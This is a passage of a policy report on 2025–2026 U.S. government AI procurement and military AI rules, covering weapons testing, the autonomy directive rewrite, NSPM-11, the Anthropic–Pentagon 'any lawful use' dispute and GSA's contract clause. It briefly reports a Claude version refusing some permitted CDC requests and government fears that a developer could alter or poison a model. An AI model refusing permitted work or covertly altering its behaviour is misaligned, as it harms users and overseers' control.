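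xAI also signed its contract too early for the newer terms to apply automatically. The April 2025 purchase memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and renewals after that date. The unbiased-AI memo tells agencies to change existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and in any case before they use an option to extend. Grok could therefore stay in federal offices until about March 2027 without a contractual duty to be truthful or neutral. Hickok calls this a "massive loophole" and wants agencies to review every current contract immediately.

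Payment terms have little force in these deals. The Energy Department's main threat is to withhold payment, but a company that charges 42 cents does not need the money. The False Claims Act allows triple damages, which would come to $1.26 on a 42-cent contract, though it also imposes a penalty for each false claim. Termination would hurt the companies more, since they presumably hope that federal staff will come to depend on their products and that agencies will later pay full price.

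OMB had warned agencies about becoming dependent on one seller. It suggested rewarding, among other practices, uniform public prices and the absence of "exclusive discounts" that push spending toward one seller. A near-free trial is nearly the opposite. However, several developers have offered their models to the government at the same time. GSA's USAi platform listed products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft, so staff could compare them before anyone paid a substantial price. Officials said the platform had no guardrails beyond those the developers provided.

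An agency will have the most leverage over these products when a trial ends, because the seller then wants a real price and any extension must include OMB's terms. The agency will also have the most to lose by refusing an extension then, since its employees may have used the chatbot daily for a year or more.

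## Weapons testing and the autonomy directive reopened, 2025–2026

The White House memos on civilian AI exclude military systems. A weapon that uses AI must instead pass the tests Congress requires of weapons in general, and some autonomous weapons also need senior review under Directive 3000.09. Both checks came under pressure in 2025 and 2026. The Pentagon halved the staff of its independent test office and then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, but none was publicly known by early December. Meanwhile, a Senate committee approved a bill that would write much of the directive into law.

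### How the Pentagon tests a weapon before buying it in bulk

Testing normally has two steps. In developmental testing, engineers from the program office and the contractor check whether the weapon meets its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions, often against people playing the enemy. The contractor's staff generally may not take part in operational testing, because they would not be there to help in combat. For a major program, federal law forbids full production until the first round of operational testing is complete. Until then, the manufacturer can build only a small batch, called low-rate initial production, to supply weapons for the tests and keep the factory running.

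Each armed service has its own agency to run these tests. Because the services also want the weapons, Congress created an independent office in 1983 to check their work. Its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and approves the test plans for major programs. After testing, the director reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The congressional defense committees must receive that report before full production begins. The law does not require a good result, so a Secretary can still buy a weapon that the director considers ineffective, though Congress will know about it.

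Congress has also opened faster routes. In 2015 it created a "middle tier" for prototypes that troops can use within five years and for proven technology that can enter production within six months. Programs on this route do not legally count as major programs, so the ban on full production before testing does not automatically apply, although the director can choose to oversee them. Programs on a separate software route are expected to deliver something usable within a year and then keep updating it. On these routes, much of the testing takes place during development or after troops have the system. The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 still apply, but the directive has no equivalent of the legal ban on full production.

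### What AI adds to a test

When an ordinary missile fails, engineers can often trace the fault to a part. If a program has learned to recognize tanks from pictures, they cannot inspect any part of it to find out whether it will mistake a tractor for a tank. Testers have to show it tractors in mud, snow and smoke and see what it does. They also have to watch the operator, who may stop checking the software after it has been right fifty times in a row.

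Directive 3000.09 requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after software changes. In 2021 the Pentagon also issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how GAO asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects how they were applying the tenets. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, four said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

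Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Testers are supposed to find risks, so the first figure is not alarming in itself. The answers on monitoring are more worrying because monitoring is the main way to catch errors that appear only in combat or after an update. The tenets are also weak as rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a formal department instruction. The Pentagon division that teaches staff about them was allowed 10 employees but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Officials agreed with GAO's recommendation to fix the understaffing but had not done so by October 22.

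Frequent updates are a deeper problem, because the law on operational testing assumes that troops will receive the same weapon that passed the test. The number of trials required shows the difficulty. To show with 95% confidence that a drone attacks the wrong object on fewer than 1% of its missions, officials would need 299 independent trials without an error, the smallest *n* for which 0.99 to the power *n* is at most 0.05. Showing an error rate below 0.1% would take 2,995. Soldiers at the second Drone Dominance competition flew an average of about 81 sorties with each type of drone, so even a perfect record there would show only, with the same confidence, that the rate was below about 3.6%.

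If the manufacturer then retrains the software, the count starts again unless someone can show that the old results still apply. The drone program's test official said soldiers' needs change every 45 days. If the software were updated that often, testers would need about 2,400 flawless trials a year to support the 1% claim.

Testers can do much of this cheaply by replaying recorded video through the new software thousands of times overnight. Replay is good at finding errors that an update introduces in familiar situations. It doesn't help with new enemy decoys, so testers still need live flights after any change that affects how the software picks targets. For minor changes, replay alone may be enough.

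### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the independent test office to 46 people, about half its previous size. He said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programs. Acting directors led the office from January 2025 until Amy Henninger took over in March 2026.

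The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The same budget request included far more money than before for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

Hegseth's argument about redundancy has some basis. The services' own agencies run the trials, so most tests can go on with a smaller central office. But Congress created the overlap on purpose, because a service that wants a weapon has a reason to set an easy test. The director's staff must know a weapon well enough to notice when its test was too easy, and for AI that means checking whether the test conditions were too much like the training data. A smaller staff will probably have to skip some programs or rely on the services' word. Programs on the fast routes are the most likely to lose attention, because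 the director must choose to get involved for them to be overseen.

Hegseth has also put pressure on the officials who approve weapons. In a memo of September 28, 2026, he told reviewers to treat any delay in handling a request for counter-drone equipment as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. He asked for one department-wide process to approve software on military networks, so that tested systems would be approved in days or weeks instead of months. A task force will also keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved fixes, so that each service need not repeat the work. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of his counter-drone guidance in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

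The shared assessments are a good idea, and delay is a real risk on a base under drone attack. But reviewers need an equally clear duty to consider the risk of approving a weapon too early. This matters especially for counter-drone guns, since Directive 3000.09 exempts many supervised defensive weapons from senior review. For those weapons, ordinary testing and safety approvals are the main protection against firing at the wrong aircraft.

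### Trump orders a new directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers AI for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other security agencies. He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and told it to review the directive every year after. He wanted the new version to keep up with fast-changing AI and to ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The memo also replaced President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI.

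The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule, as CSIS notes, and its first version lasted more than ten years. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology will be out of date within six months. That is a good reason for an annual review. But a weapon often takes years to develop, so a program could pass its first senior review under one set of rules and face different ones at the second. Each review will also be an opportunity to loosen the rules without a vote in Congress.

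Trump's memo required all AI that the security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The most important term for weapons is "controllable", which means that someone can monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This is a looser standard than human approval of each attack, and the memo sets no time limit for the correction. For a missile that hits its target twenty seconds after launch, an officer could argue that fixing the software before the next launch is enough. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

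Controllability is also broader than the directive. CSIS points out that it applies to AI systems themselves, not only to the munitions they direct, so it would cover a program that recommends targets to an officer. Pentagon officials could extend some protection to targeting software by adding controllability to the existing rules, but they would weaken those rules if they used it in place of the ones on supervision. Testers could measure controllability if the Pentagon set a maximum time between an error and its correction.

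Several other parts of the memo bear on testing:

- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to send the White House standard methods for testing national security AI. Officials may publish these "where appropriate".
- A plan for computing resources should include a test range for national security AI, if Congress pays for it.
- A new policy must govern AI in national security systems. It should match the rules for civilian AI as far as appropriate, which could bring impact assessments and monitoring to some military software.
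- No company may be able to make material changes to an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. This would help testers, who cannot vouch for software that a seller changes without telling them.
- A classified annex covers "sensitive national security issues", so the public may never see some of the rules.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, did not see the memo as a dramatic break and thought it stressed the right things about testing. He told Breaking Defense (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*) that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. "Speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen," he said. Michael Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 version of the directive, also saw more continuity than change. He told NOTUS that he was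 not very worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have that incentive because unreliable weapons endanger their own troops, but it is weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians.

### No published rewrite by December

The Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense) lists its directives on a public website, *DoW Issuances*. In mid-August 2026, three weeks before the deadline, the site still showed the January 25, 2023 version of the autonomy directive, with no amendments. No replacement was publicly known by early December, three months after the deadline, so there is no new text to assess.

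A delay seems more likely than a new version that the public cannot read. The list includes directives that only people with department credentials can open, and even one whose title is classified, so a restricted version would probably still appear there with a new date. The 2023 rules, including the senior reviews and the exemptions, therefore probably still apply.

The delay may be a good sign if officials are using the time to settle the harder questions, such as CSIS's question of whether software that commands weapons is itself a weapon. Just Security favors a more limited update of the definitions. But the Pentagon has kept buying drones in the meantime, and a firm designing one now has to guess whether its software will need senior review when the drone is ready.

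### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after Trump signed the memo, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) worried that a rewrite in 90 days could shorten testing or reduce commanders' control over the use of force. He asked for answers by June 26 to six sets of questions:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and from targeting recommendations that AI produces?
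2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allied bases and airspace?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy will manipulate a system into hitting friendly troops or civilians?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
5. Have allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in, or passing through, their territory, and how often?
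6. Which staff handle the risk of civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have any of its own?

The second and third questions contain his most original argument. A host country might restrict American bases or flights after an autonomous weapon killed its citizens, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident, for instance by feeding false signals to a system that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. If he is right, testers have to measure how often a weapon hits its target and also try to trick it into hitting someone else. The current directive already requires such tests, so his concern is whether the rewrite keeps them and leaves time for them.

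His first question also applies to software that only recommends targets, which the directive does not clearly cover. A week after sending the letter, Gallego told NOTUS he had not heard back.

### Two versions of the defense bill

Congress had so far mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons, such as yearly lists of approvals and notices of waivers. The fiscal 2026 defense act added provisions on legal reviews to those reports, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which it finished on June 10, 2026. The text, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, mostly follows a bill that two Democrats, Reed and Senator Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier.

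The committee would make the directive's senior review a legal requirement and keep its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS reported that the bill does not specify what that judgment would look like. But Liang lists features the systems must have, and testers could check most of them directly.

| What the Senate text requires | How testers might check it |
|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the system | Stage wrong target choices and see whether operators notice in time |
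| Someone can intervene or end an attack | Order aborts at random moments and count how many work |
| Fail-safes allow manual control | Shut down the targeting software in mid-mission |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | Compare their screens with the test range's own records |
| The system records its target data and logic | Ask an outsider to reconstruct an attack from the log |
| Commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" | No direct test; it depends on orders and discipline |

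The independent test office would have to ensure that the systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The committee proposed giving the office more work in the same budget cycle in which the Pentagon wanted to cut its funding by two-thirds. Congress can refuse the cut, but if it doesn't, the testing provisions will have little effect.

The text would also create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This may be the most useful provision for software that changes often, because rare errors seldom occur often enough in a single program to reveal a pattern. Aviation regulators have learned a great deal from reports of near misses. The record will work only if units report honestly, which they are less likely to do if a report can delay a weapon they want.

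The hardest question is how the requirements for supervision and termination apply to a weapon that has lost its radio link. The 2023 directive allows the Pentagon to approve an autonomous weapon that no operator can reach after launch. If the Senate's requirement means that an operator must always be able to stop an attack, it would rule out many of the weapons the Pentagon wants for use under jamming. If it means only that the design must include a stop command, a drone could comply and still be unstoppable once the enemy jams the signal. A compromise would require a weapon to break off its attack whenever it loses contact, unless senior officials have approved it to continue.

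The committee would ban the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2 proposal for a broader ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, so AI could still draw up the list of targets from which a president chooses.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 5, the day Trump signed his memo. It would direct the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate text, but it is less specific and defers more to the department. Pentagon officials could revise the directive at every annual review under the House version, but they would have to go back to Congress to drop the Senate's requirement for a way to end an attack. That makes the House approach easier to adapt if a requirement turns out to be unworkable. Horowitz trusts the Pentagon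 with the details but favors legislation on the central issue, the human role in decisions to use force.

The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and Liang called the Senate provisions' path to passage uncertain. Congress had probably not enacted them by early December, because the Senate draft also includes a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, and Vincent reported that on November 30 officials were still waiting for legislation on such a command. Congress usually finishes the yearly defense act in December. If negotiators settle on the House approach, the main American rules on autonomous weapons will stay in a directive that the Pentagon is already late in rewriting.

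## The dispute over "any lawful use", 2026

The Pentagon's leaders can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic insisted on contract terms that barred the military from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon could not change these terms alone. Officials demanded the right to any lawful use of the models. When the company refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled it a supply chain risk. By December, one federal court had ruled that this was illegal retaliation, and another had upheld a second version of the label.

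### The January memo

Hegseth set the policy in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), signed on January 9. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under an *any lawful use* term, the seller may not forbid a use that the law allows. Developers commonly have a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do with a model. Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Accepting the term thus became a minimum requirement for selling AI to the Pentagon.

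Much of the memo was about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He also created a board that could waive any requirement that Congress had not written into law. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Yet he added his own alignment requirement, giving officials 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" and use them in choosing models, even though he would not accept sellers' conditions on how the military uses their models.

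### Two limits on paper

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the negotiations. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already loosened its usage policy for the military to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

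Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these two limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone told it, and it could not change a model or shut it off after delivery. This weakens the strongest claims on both sides, because the company could not veto an operation and its limits would have protected people only as far as the Pentagon chose to honor them.

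In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and it agreed to drop all but two. From December 4 to March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

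### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implies that the government needs its product. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

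On February 27, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the label and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform, and the State Department, the Treasury and other agencies began cutting ties within days.

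Hegseth signed formal determinations afterward, on March 3, under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

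The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. It also canceled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Government lawyers later argued in the California court that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. The judge said that was because of her order blocking the ban.

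### What other developers accepted

The Pentagon already had other suppliers. It had chosen Google's Gemini for GenAI.mil, then OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon said it would break with Anthropic.

Less is public about what these companies agreed to. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was writing about a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss, so his opinion is weak evidence about the terms. If the safety layer is software that blocks certain requests, it could be stronger than Anthropic's limits, because it would not depend on the buyer keeping a promise. Its value would depend on who controls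 the software and whether the Pentagon can have it removed.

A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. In California, 38 people from major AI companies told the judge that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

### Two courts and two designations

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. One, in a federal trial court in San Francisco, challenged Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under Section 3252. The other, filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, challenged the designation under the 2018 act.

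| Date in 2026 | Court | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Should the ban, the order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation stop while the case continues? | Yes |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Should the 2018 act designation stop during the court's review? | No, but the court sped up the case |
| August 27 | Northern District of California | Were the ban, the order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation legal? | No, on most of Anthropic's claims |
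| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Did the 2018 act and the Constitution allow the designation under that act? | Yes, by 2 votes to 1 |

In March, Judge Rita Lin restored the situation that existed before Trump's post. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers lawfully.

In April, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed the harm of leaving the label in place against the harm of suspending it, without deciding whether the label was legal. Leaving it in place posed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", while suspending it raised the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. The judges also found that Anthropic had not shown that its speech had suffered during the case, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Together, the two orders left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other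 agencies, according to MeriTalk.

Lin's main finding in August was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly. She rejected this because the two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, and nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memo justifying the supply chain risk label also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

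She also found that Anthropic had a constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She held that Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, and that openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage. The law also required Hegseth to explain why milder measures would fail, and he had not. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written the assessment. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. Lin rejected the claim that Trump's ban exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

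The government's reasons changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no such access, the government argued that the company might poison a future version. The government's lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust in the company.

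In September, the D.C. Circuit ruled on whether the 2018 act allowed Hegseth to exclude Anthropic immediately, and whether doing so violated the Constitution. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

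The majority's concern had come up at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". That concern applies to every large language model, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The better argument for the majority is that a seller's objections to some military uses are relevant to whether its next model will perform them, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess a Secretary's wartime forecast of that risk. Still, it is hard to believe that Michael saw Anthropic as a saboteur, because on the morning of March 4, the day after the formal designation, he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

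The Pentagon lost in August but said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven targeting software. Lin's ruling did not prevent this, since she had acknowledged that the department may choose its own suppliers.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Pentagon declined to comment. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

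No decision on the petition was publicly known by early December. The designation under the 2018 act therefore still kept Anthropic out of Pentagon systems, while Lin's ruling protected its business with civilian agencies and its other work with defense contractors. The government's appeal of her March order had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Who should set the limits

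The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can investigate a Secretary, but neither can remove the head of a software company. Contract limits also need interpreting, and a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's lawyers to decide whether a use counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, officials had good reason to refuse an arrangement so poorly suited to war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that the military "needs full access to Anthropic's models" if they are part of its sensitive systems.

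Government lawyers had less success with two incidents. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody in the record suggested malice. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

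These arguments justify buying from another company, but not ordering contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The government eventually stopped defending that order.

Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. Amodei wrote in February that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". A developer knows its model's failures better than a new customer does, and errors in choosing targets kill people. Proving that a weapon rarely picks the wrong target can take hundreds of error-free trials, and Hegseth's aim of using new models within 30 days of release leaves little time for such testing.

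On surveillance, the company argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about a person that no analyst has time to combine. A model could combine such records for millions of people, and an "any lawful use" term permits this if it is legal.

Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military very little. But a supplier had some reason to want his assurance on weapons in writing. It was stricter than Directive 3000.09, under which senior officials can approve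 weapons that choose their own targets without an operator, and Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive four months later.

Anthropic's position also has weaknesses. Its limits covered little of what the military does with AI. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had been used in a U.S. strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's lines. Anthropic could also relax its limits whenever it judged its models ready, and it would profit from doing so.

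There is a good case that Congress should settle these questions by statute, rather than leave them to contracts or company usage policies. A contract binds only one seller, so the Pentagon can get the same use from another, and a company can change its usage policy overnight. A statute would bind every agency it covers, whichever model the agency bought, and the people who passed it would answer to voters. The two sides have argued that elected officials should decide and that surveillance law is out of date. Both arguments support legislation, because members of Congress are elected and only Congress can update the law. Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, also favors a statute on the human role in using force.

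The practical objection to relying on legislation is that Congress is slow, and even the Senate committee's text on autonomous weapons would not cover surveillance. Until Congress acts, a contract limit is better than nothing for people at risk, if the buyer keeps to it. But a limit the seller cannot monitor is a poor substitute for a law that inspectors general and courts can enforce.

### Trump's order to end contracts

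In June the dispute led Trump to set a rule for other suppliers. His memo NSPM-11, published by the White House, tells national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memo's policies. This applies even where the company is only a subcontractor. An agency can grant a waiver for up to one year, for example for an urgent operation or testing, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

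The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as an order to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and notes that people largely see it as a response to the Anthropic case. Trump's wording is less direct and never mentions usage policies. The closest rule is that no company may have the "capability to prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on. A company with a purely contractual limit, like Anthropic's, could argue that it has no such capability, which would be harder for a company whose software blocks forbidden requests. Read literally, the rule is therefore stricter on software limits, the kind that might work.

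Trump also allowed agencies to end such contracts for default or for convenience. Ending one for default normally requires a breach, and a company does not breach its existing contract by declining a new term. Agencies would therefore probably use the standard convenience clause, which does not require them to prove fault. NSPM-11 does not cover ordinary civilian purchases, for which GSA drafted its own clause in 2026.

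### How hard the models were to replace

The Pentagon needed about six months to remove Claude. During that time, while fighting a war in Iran, it was relying on a company it had called an unacceptable threat to national security. Anthropic pointed to this contradiction when it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the label. The threat to use the Defense Production Act and Michael's email of March 4 also suggest that officials badly wanted to keep Claude.

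The Pentagon still replaced it, even in Maven. The military could switch within half a year because several companies offered comparable models without the two limits, though there is little public evidence on whether the replacements work as well. A single supplier that insists on a limit therefore has only temporary bargaining power. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had also insisted on the two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, give up the best models or try to compel a company to supply one.

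Anthropic had more bargaining power with its newest model, Mythos, because officials were more willing to make exceptions when no rival had an equivalent. On April 7 it announced that it would offer Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. News outlets reported at about that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Breaking Defense reported that NSPM-11 allows a waiver for the NSA's use of Mythos, even though the memo was aimed largely at Anthropic.

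The government's power came more from its influence over other customers than from its own purchases. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, because defense contractors are also its customers. The estimate comes from a company seeking a court order, but more than a hundred customers did ask about the consequences of working with Anthropic, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

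Lin blocked the order to contractors in March, 27 days after Hegseth posted it. Anthropic could afford to sue in two courts at once while it continued selling to businesses. A small supplier with one large federal customer probably could not, and would be more likely to accept the "any lawful use" term.

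## The standard contract clause for civilian language models, 2026

On March 6, 2026, three days after Hegseth signed the formal designations against Anthropic, GSA published a draft clause that would have freed civilian agencies from sellers' limits on use, much as the Pentagon wanted for itself. A clause in GSA's shared contracts can apply to much of the civilian market. By the time the clause took effect on October 19, GSA had dropped the term lifting sellers' limits and replaced a ban on ideological judgments with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" toward factual answers.

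GSA first planned to add the clause to its Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, in an update after a two-week comment period. After industry objected, it extended the comment deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of that update, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA published a second draft on June 17 as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and more than 75 comments had arrived by August.

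GSA issued the final text of the clause on September 28 in memo RGO-2026-01, which collects its class deviations. Contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to use it in new solicitations from October 19. They may add it to an existing contract if the seller gets something in return, under Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. Formal rulemaking comes later. Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, does not expect to publish marked-up changes to the agency's rules and suggests that readers use AI tools to compare versions.

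| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature, including office software |
| Seller's right to refuse uses | None under its own policies | "Any lawful" license withdrawn | License not restored |
| Model behavior | "Commercial efforts" toward truthfulness and neutrality | Stricter neutrality duty | "Reasonable efforts" toward factual answers |
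| Foreign models | Banned | Prefer U.S. models; no parts controlled by adversary governments | Foreign-control limits, with exceptions for fully open models |
| Subcontractors | Contractor answers for every provider | Four roles, each with its own flow-down clause | Flow-down only to firms that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
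| Seller's share of removal costs after termination for cause | "Reasonable" costs, no cap | Cap set in each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

### The seller's right to refuse

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required an irrevocable license to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the seller's "discretionary policies", but did not require the seller to retrain the model or alter its weights.

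That exception would have given developers that wanted to keep their limits on misuse a reason to build them into training, where they are harder to adjust for a single customer. Developers limit misuse partly by training a model to decline some requests and partly by running separate filters that block prompts or answers. Under the draft, a seller would probably have had to switch off its filters for federal users but could have left trained refusals alone.

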